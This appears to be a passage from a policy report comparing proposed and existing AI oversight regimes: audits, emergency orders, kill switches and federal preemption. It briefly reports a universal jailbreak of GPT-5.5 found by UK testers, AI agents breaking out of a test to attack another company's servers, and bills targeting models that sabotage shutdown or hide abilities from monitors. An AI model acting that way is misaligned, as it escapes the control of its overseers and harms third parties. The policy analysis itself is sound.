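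Auditors have a right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. The company can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it, so the Act gives them no right to see more of an audit than the public sees.

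The Illinois attorney general can sue a developer that skips the required audit or breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the audit rule covers. A bad audit report carries no penalty of its own, although it could help the attorney general to prove a case. Illinois also doesn't license auditors and has no procedure for re-checking their work. California will vet auditors but doesn't require companies to hire them.

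If Congress passes an equivalent federal law that requires independent audits, as the FRONTIER Act would, a developer may be able to satisfy Illinois's requirements by complying with the federal law.

### An industry body, or evaluators the White House can call

American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. This private body writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, and some people in Washington want one for AI.

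Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, described the proposal in September 2026. The companies would agree on minimum standards and show the government, through intermediaries, that they met them. He reported that many observers expected the body either never to form or to have little power, partly because members sceptical of safety rules could weaken the standards. FINRA can enforce its rules because a statute makes membership compulsory, so a broker it expels can no longer operate. A developer expelled from an AI body without such a statute could continue training models.

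Leicht wants the government to start using outside evaluators now. He argues that AI is moving faster than Congress can follow, and that officials who know too little will either do nothing or overreact. Evaluators would investigate incidents, work permanently inside the companies, and communicate directly with the government. They would watch each company as a whole rather than test one model at a time.

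He gives four reasons for using private evaluators instead of civil servants. The government lacks the expertise. Its departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and an outside group can work for whichever department wins. Evaluators already know the companies' staff and culture, while researchers would stop talking if an intelligence agency joined their chat channel. Finally, he thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

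The evaluators would have no power to order changes. If something went wrong, a White House official would call the head of the company and say to let the evaluators in. Leicht expects companies to comply because they don't want a fight with the administration, especially before selling shares to the public. He calls this arrangement "objectionable" and would prefer a law, but he doubts that Congress will pass one in time.

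Leicht also worries about capture, because the familiarity that helps evaluators work inside a company makes them less likely to confront it. He thinks the danger is greater while companies can choose whether to be evaluated, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be tougher. He still expects blind spots, even if evaluators rotate and more organisations enter the field. The government would have to oversee the evaluators, which requires some of the official expertise he says it lacks. He leaves this as an open problem, but argues that checking evaluators is somewhat easier than checking the training of a frontier model.

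Another difficulty with his proposal is that staff may speak freely to evaluators precisely because evaluators are not government agents. Once staff know that evaluators can call an official, they might stop talking openly to them in the chat channel too. A statute could at least specify what evaluators must report and what they may keep confidential, whereas employees would have to guess under an arrangement based on phone calls.

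| Design | Who sets the standard | Must developers use it? | Who vets the checkers | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Government sets outcomes, private regulators set the details | Yes | Government licenses and audits them | The private regulator penalises the developer |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | IVOs propose their own methods under state criteria | No | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | Possible evidence in a lawsuit |
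| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | The attorney general may sue over breaches of the Act |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The industry, with government guidance | Only if a law makes membership compulsory | The industry body | Depends on the powers it gets |
| Leicht's interim plan | The administration, case by case | Under political pressure | The government, in a way he leaves open | A call from the White House |

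### What happened in other industries

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of good practice on safety and pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results by comparing the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government with what its size and type of business would predict. Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members.

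Firms chose whether to join the association, so the study can't prove that membership made any firm perform worse. Its results are consistent with companies using the programme's reputation to cover poor performance. At that time the programme required no outside verification, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, which the White House Accord lacks.

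**Nuclear power.** After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include experienced staff from other plants inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. Company heads learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

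Peer pressure worked better in the nuclear industry than in the chemical industry, but nuclear companies also feared a federal regulator. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then attacked the owner's recovery plans, and the company's top executives left the following year. INPO's criticism alone seems unlikely to have forced them out, because it had not done so before the shutdown.

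AI developers share some of this interest, since one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. But most American power companies had their own territories and lost little by teaching one another, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. INPO's reports are also confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold its copies from the public. Voters cannot easily judge an overseer whose reports are secret. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, and both INPO and the commission had missed it.

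The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to approve some of the work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own authorised employees under an FAA-approved programme. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Investigators for the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, and none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of the authorised staff who responded reported possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees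 individually and restricted its power to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features.

State backing did not help much in this case, because the people using the state's authority still depended on Boeing for their careers. The FAA could have withdrawn the company's permission, but it first needed to know that something was wrong. An AI regulator that accepted certificates from a verifier chosen by the developer would have the same problem unless it repeated some of the tests itself.

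**Breast implants.** In Europe, the maker of a high-risk medical device chooses and pays a private certifier approved by national authorities. A certificate from any approved certifier lets the maker sell the device throughout the European Union. Under this system, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world, and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, checked PIP's quality system for years, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing.

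TÜV Rheinland was deceived, so the case does not prove that it went easy on a client. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, though they had to act on signs of trouble. The EU has since required unannounced inspections. A 2012 investigation gives better evidence that certifiers compete on leniency. Undercover reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant based on a model with known faults and found certifiers prepared to let it onto the market. When a manufacturer can choose among dozens of certifiers, it needs only one lax certifier to get a faulty device approved.

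The Illinois audits share some features with the PIP inspections. The developer chooses the auditor, the Act does not explicitly allow auditors to arrive unannounced, and officials receive a report that the developer has redacted. Unlike the implant makers, which had to use an approved certifier, AI developers do not have to use an approved auditor.

### When the auditor should be a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to find out when governments do the work themselves. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. The paper divides each audit into designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and records who does each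 part.

Public bodies tended to do more when four conditions were present:

- Failure could do great harm to outsiders.
- The risks were poorly understood.
- It was expensive to verify a company's claims.
- The auditor needed sensitive information.

Public bodies were also more involved in audits in industries with only a few large companies, where a public agency can keep up with the number of audits. In aviation, they were heavily involved in all three parts of the audit. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, while the government supervised the auditors.

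Frontier AI meets most of these conditions, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, take part directly in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. If the state accredited private auditors and punished bad work, they could check a company's management, most of its security and its scores on standard tests. In the hospital example, a government team would try to make the model attack copied networks, and a private firm would check whether the company had followed its own release procedure.

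This division is sensible, but the study describes what governments do and does not measure how well it works. The researchers assume that an audit regime performs better when the auditor suits the conditions. Their aviation example shows why that assumption is risky, because the FAA had a large formal role but still missed what Boeing's authorised staff knew about the 737 MAX.

The researchers also estimated how many people a public AI auditor would need. The American regime for aircraft employed about 1,800 people, which became 600 to 900 when adjusted to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. The regime for medical devices employed about 1,200, which became 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity gave an estimate of 1,250 to 2,000, but the researchers had scaled it up from a staff of only 40, so it is weak evidence. They call all the figures rough and conclude that a country like the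 United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains as risky and concentrated as it appears. Where private firms did the auditing and the state only supervised them, as in company accounting, the public staff numbered fewer than 30. A government could hire 30 supervisors fairly quickly, but the dangerous tests would still need a much larger team.

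## Who can order a company to stop or change course

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested its safeguards. The model could carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, so it mattered whether the model would refuse such requests from ordinary users. In six hours, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model on its own judgement.

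No law lets the institute forbid a release, and it sees unreleased models only because the companies agree to show them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also depends on the companies' consent.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this. It told agencies to set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. A developer can therefore release a model despite unfavourable findings from the government's testers, as it can after a bad report from an auditor under the White House Accord.

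Voluntary testing can still do some good. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute broke them, and a company may be glad to hear about a flaw before criminals find it. But the testers can't require a company to act if it thinks they are wrong.

### What turns a finding into a correction

Suppose that two weeks before a release, an auditor reports that the new model gives serious help with attacks on power grids. An attacker could use it to find weaknesses in the software that controls substations and learn how to exploit them. The company disagrees, saying that its safeguards block such requests and that a determined attacker could find most of the information online.

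The dispute will stay inside the company unless something, such as a legal duty on the auditor to tell the government, triggers an outside decision. Some authority then needs power over a model that no customer has used yet. The law has to set a standard of proof, a deadline for the decision, a penalty for ignoring it and a way to appeal. It also has to specify what happens if the authority does nothing, because that default decides the outcome whenever officials are slow, short of staff or unwilling to upset the company.

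The standard of proof for holding back a model should depend on the cost of delaying a safe model and the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Suppose a major blackout would cost $20 billion, and a 45-day delay for repairs would cost the company and its customers $900 million. The delay is worthwhile if the repairs reduce the chance of a blackout by more than 4.5 percentage points. If officials had to show that an attack was more likely than not, they would have to allow a model with a 40 per cent chance of causing a blackout. But they could stop almost any capable model if they only had to show that an attack was conceivable. None of the laws and bills below sets a percentage, and nobody could estimate one precisely, but their wording implies a higher or lower standard.

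### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The European Commission can order a frontier developer to take a model off the market. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, such as the risk that someone uses a model to help attack Europe's electricity networks.

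The Commission can start by demanding documents and information. If those are not enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

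Under the Act, these measures are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The Commission has strong powers but might not use them in time to prevent the release in the power-grid case. The Act does not require private auditors to report to the Commission. An independent scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert, but only if its members learn of the problem. Under the voluntary code of practice that most leading developers signed in 2025, a developer gives the AI Office its risk report by the time it releases the model, which could be two weeks too late.

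The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The company's duty to assess and reduce risks gives the Commission a reason to ask questions before the release, but the company could argue that there is nothing to restrict until the model is on the market. The Commission has no deadline for deciding, and if it does nothing, the release goes ahead. Even a successful order would cover only the European market, so a customer elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European grid.

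As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a market restriction under these powers, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A similar pace would be far too slow for a model due for release in two weeks, although the Commission could ask for information or open talks with the company much sooner.

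### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover training and internal use as well as release. An order would normally also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

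The bill would require only some auditors to warn the Secretary about a dangerous model. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. If this verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A wider group of developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but that auditor would have no duty to warn the Secretary. In the power-grid case, whether the Secretary had to be told would depend on which of the two wrote the report.

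The company would have several legal arguments. The bill sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is nearly the same as in Illinois. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if the help is not publicly available, so the company would point to what attackers can already find online. It would also argue that the risk was not imminent, which the bill defines only as "present or impending". The government could reply that a release in two weeks makes the danger impending, and the company could answer that nothing is impending until someone plans an attack.

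If the verifier used its full 72 hours, the Secretary would have 11 days before the release. The emergency procedure would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
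3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. If the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order.
4. A final order requires a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

The company could then ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., to overturn the final order, for example because it was arbitrary. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A provisional order would be harder to challenge, since courts could hear only constitutional objections before the final order. The company could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence.

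If the verifier thinks the danger is serious but not imminent, it would send its report to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security and to the company at the same time. On the ordinary schedule, the company would have 14 days to describe its planned response, making its answer due on the day of the release. The verifier would then have another week to say whether the plan was good enough. A faster schedule applies when new information overturns an earlier favourable report, but even then the verifier's opinion might not arrive until release day. Neither schedule would delay the release. The bill would fine a company for failing to reply, but it leaves the deadline for carrying out the corrections to later regulations.

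Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and the bill sets no deadline for answering a verifier's warning. If the Secretary ignores the warning, the company can release the model.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. By mid-November, it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including mandatory independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never backed a federal requirement of this kind.

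Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. It would let states keep stricter laws (see the dispute over federal override below). Lau and colleagues cite a report that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of these reported changes would require the Secretary to respond to a warning. Obernolte had not agreed to the revision by early December.

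### Anthropic's draft, which starts with a judge

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), under the bill the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order it, and no other federal agency could suspend one.

The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each large developer, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The threshold of harm is about the same. An attack on a power grid would qualify if the evaluator thought the harm could reach that threshold and would come soon.

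The two proposals differ on whether a release can go ahead while the facts are in dispute. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop the release first, so any losses from the delay fall on the company. Anthropic's draft lets the company carry on until a judge agrees with the government, so the public bears the risk in the meantime. That period might be short, since federal judges can grant temporary orders within days in urgent cases, but government lawyers would have to turn a technical report into a convincing court application in the 11 days left before the release.

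Anthropic would be subject to this law and clearly gains from a high threshold and a single authority. Its draft still has merit, because a judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary is, and a company that trusted the procedure might fight it less. However, the judge could not act unless the Commerce Department brought a case.

### Review by a security agency before release

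The American AI Security Act would require the government to review certain AI models whether or not an auditor had raised a concern. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

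The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. The company could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead.

In the power-grid case, the NSA should already have the model when the auditor reports. If the company had submitted it 30 days before the planned release, the agency would be on the sixteenth day of its review, with 14 days left and the option of 30 more. It could use the auditor's evidence to decide what to test. It would not need to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, because every covered model goes through the same review.

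This is the strongest of the American proposals on timing, but its deadline gives the company little reason to answer the agency's questions quickly, because the company gains if the review runs late. A better rule would pause the clock while the agency waits for information it has requested. The deadline does protect developers from a review that never ends, and it gives the government a reason to hire enough testers. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

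A Senate bill introduced in 2025, S. 2938, would reverse this default. As introduced, it would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. Under both bills, the developer rather than the public would have to wait if the government isn't ready.

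### The AI Kill Switch Act and unreleased models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down its systems or take a smaller step, such as cutting off some users. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other essential services. Officials could then inspect the company's premises to check that it had obeyed.

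A company given an order under this bill would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused and the order would stay in place, whereas under Gottheimer's bill the company is freed if the government doesn't respond. A company could also challenge an order under this bill in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

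The Secretary cannot issue the order, though, until determining that a "covered incident has occurred" outside structured testing. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. In the power-grid case, nobody has attacked anything and the evidence comes from a test, so the Secretary could not act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, which is broader than the power the bill provides.

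Read literally, the bill also excludes a model that has never been on sale, because a covered company must offer the technology to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule every year, and could perhaps extend them to unreleased models. But the rule-making provision does not mention the requirement, set out elsewhere in the bill, that an incident must already have happened.

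The Hugging Face attack shows why these definitions matter. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers. Even then, the bill might not cover the models, because the research model behind most of the attack was not for sale and GPT-5.6 Sol was too new to have earned anything the year before. A court might read "technology" broadly enough to cover all of a company's models, but Congress could avoid the argument by naming internal models in the bill.

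Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants it to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unpassed bills expire.

| Scheme | Who could stop the release in the power-grid case | What the authority must show | If it does nothing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
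| EU AI Act | European Commission, for the EU market, though its power before release is open to dispute | For risk-reduction measures, a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Release goes ahead | In force, enforceable since August |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead | In two House committees, revision under way |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | A near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | Release goes ahead | Private draft |
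| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Dangerous capabilities found in its review | Release goes ahead after the deadline | In two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, until there is an incident | An incident outside testing | Release goes ahead | In one House committee |
| June 2026 order, and the US and UK institutes | Nobody | Nothing, because testing is voluntary | Release goes ahead | In operation |

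### Would the penalties work?

A company that ignored an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would face a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay either amount daily and keep most of its revenue.

Criminal penalties are probably the bigger deterrent, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who deliberately broke an emergency order, or told someone else to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. The Attorney General could also get a court order requiring the company to comply, without having to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

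These penalties matter only after an authority has issued an order. In the power-grid case, the company would be more likely to release the model lawfully while officials were still deciding whether to issue one.

### Can governments use these powers well?

Governments have few people who can settle a technical dispute with a frontier developer. In the power-grid case, the Commerce Secretary would have to choose between an auditor who had studied the model for weeks and the company that built it. The Kill Switch Act relies on CISA, but Transformer reported in April that the agency lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then one of the most capable models at hacking. Transformer also relayed a report that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run its testing centre, then changed its mind while he was starting the job.

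The British institute shows that a government can hire people good enough to break a leading company's safeguards in a day. An authority also doesn't have to repeat every test itself. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary check earlier findings by requiring a company to get an extra assessment or ordering a licensed verifier to produce a report. Gottheimer thinks private testers are no substitute for the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. The lack of clearances is a particular problem for power grids, where the best evidence about an enemy's plans may be secret. Public testers and private auditors would need each other's help, and an agency without enough staff would have to trust one side or the other.

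A more serious objection is that a government with the power to stop a model could use that power to punish its developer for political reasons. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, although the NSA, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. When Anthropic went to court, the judges declined to limit the label while they considered the case. Other developers will have noticed the episode, even though it does not prove that the government acted out of spite. Under Gottheimer's bill, an agency of the Defense Department would review every major American model before release.

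Officials can also misuse a power by not exercising it. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer suspected of chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though nobody has established that they did. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both make Lutnick's office the only federal authority that could act against a dangerous model.

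The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against punishment. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order and publish it, with redactions where necessary. Congress must get a copy of any order within three days. Orders expire, and the Secretary must lift one when the danger has passed. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if the White House tried to impose such a restriction informally, such as by phone.

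But the Secretary can appoint the officer who hears the company's objections, and courts can't review an order until it is final. Congress could reduce the danger by letting a judge review provisional orders within a few days, while the orders stay in force. This would borrow from Anthropic's draft without making the public wait for a judge's approval.

The bill has much weaker safeguards against inaction. State attorneys general can ask to receive the verifiers' warnings, so a Secretary could not easily keep one secret. The attorneys general could sue a developer for breaking the audit rules but could not ask for an emergency order. One solution would be to give the Secretary five days to answer a warning in writing, and then let the verifier or a state attorney general take the evidence to a judge. Some of those lawsuits would be political too, but the judge would still have to find evidence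 of danger.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can also do harm. A model that finds weaknesses in grid software can help engineers repair them, and a foreign competitor might release something similar first. The auditor may also be wrong. If the order stays in force for the full 45 days and the model turns out to be safe, the company will have lost sales and its customers will have gone without a better product.

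A narrow order reduces this drawback. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access instead of stopping the whole model. In the power-grid case, the Secretary could let electricity companies' security teams use the model while keeping it from the general public. The order must also describe any correction that would remove the danger. Similarly, under European law, the Commission can accept a developer's commitments and make them binding.

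Earlier review would also help. Much of the difficulty in this case comes from having only two weeks between the report and the release. A verifier that had followed the model through training might have reported the problem months earlier, when a delay would have been far less disruptive. This is one reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's continuing assessments to a single test of the finished model, even if a security agency also reviews that model before release.

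### The dispute over federal override

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, or preempted, state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the idea had already caused Trahan trouble. The version introduced in July was narrower, but its override had no end date.

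Supporters want one national set of rules. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. At a debate reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do it.

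These are weak arguments for this bill. Its federal duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few small businesses can afford. It also leaves states free to protect children online, so the conflict over age checks would remain. Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and is little help in judging how much a few frontier developers would save by following one audit rule instead of three.

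A more persuasive argument for federal control is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. A model released in California can help someone attack a power grid in Texas, and 50 states can't each employ a team of frontier AI experts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes a broad override, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks. He wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

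Opponents fear that Congress will replace the stricter state laws with something weaker. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year override, warning that technology companies would use it in court against state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the override.

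The July bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules covers anyone who builds an AI model, but its own duty to report incidents covers only developers above the computing threshold, so a smaller developer might not have to report to anyone. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if models trained with less computing became just as dangerous. The bill also bars states from requiring developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. It does not expressly mention state orders to halt a dangerous model, so the courts might have to decide whether such an order was lawful.

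The federal government can also influence state laws without overriding them. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition, but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

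Trahan's November outline tries to answer the critics by making the federal rules a minimum. States could keep or pass more protective laws, and the federal rules would replace only weaker ones. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies close to a single standard without reducing anyone's protection. With only a minimum, companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. Courts would also have to decide which law was more protective when, for example, one required more frequent audits and the other required better access.

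A federal minimum is still the better choice while the federal system is untested, because states could act if the Commerce Department did not. Lieu also says he would reject a federal ceiling, and the bill he is drafting on testing, auditing and disclosure would set a minimum. Even after their gains in November, Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and the president expressly avoided compulsory approval in his June order.

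## How elected bodies and the public control the overseer

The American bills would let a cabinet secretary, a security agency or a judge decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale. They could misuse that power or never use it, so someone has to oversee them too. Government oversight is democratic when voters, mostly through the people they elect, can find out what the overseer did, make it explain its decisions, and change its rules or its leaders.

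Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets a minimum standard for governments' use of AI, which he calls "weak" democratic control. Citizens must know which systems the government uses, that use must follow laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and an authority outside the executive must supervise it. These conditions also suit an agency that oversees AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute does poorly on the second condition because it has no statutory power, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Australia's AI Safety Institute began with A$30 million and a purely advisory role, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Ministers could close either institute without parliament repealing a law.

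### What each instrument can compel

If the Commerce Secretary received the auditor's warning about the model that can help attack power grids and did nothing, legislators and the public could respond in several ways.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | The agency must do what the law orders, such as review every covered model | If the law says "may", officials can choose to do nothing |
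| Appointment and removal rules | A nominee must face questions, and a minister can't fire a protected official over an unwelcome finding | The same protection makes it harder to remove someone incompetent |
| Budget | The agency must justify its plans to get money | A cut also weakens oversight of the companies |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Witnesses must testify and hand over documents | Slow if a witness resists, and weak against people abroad |
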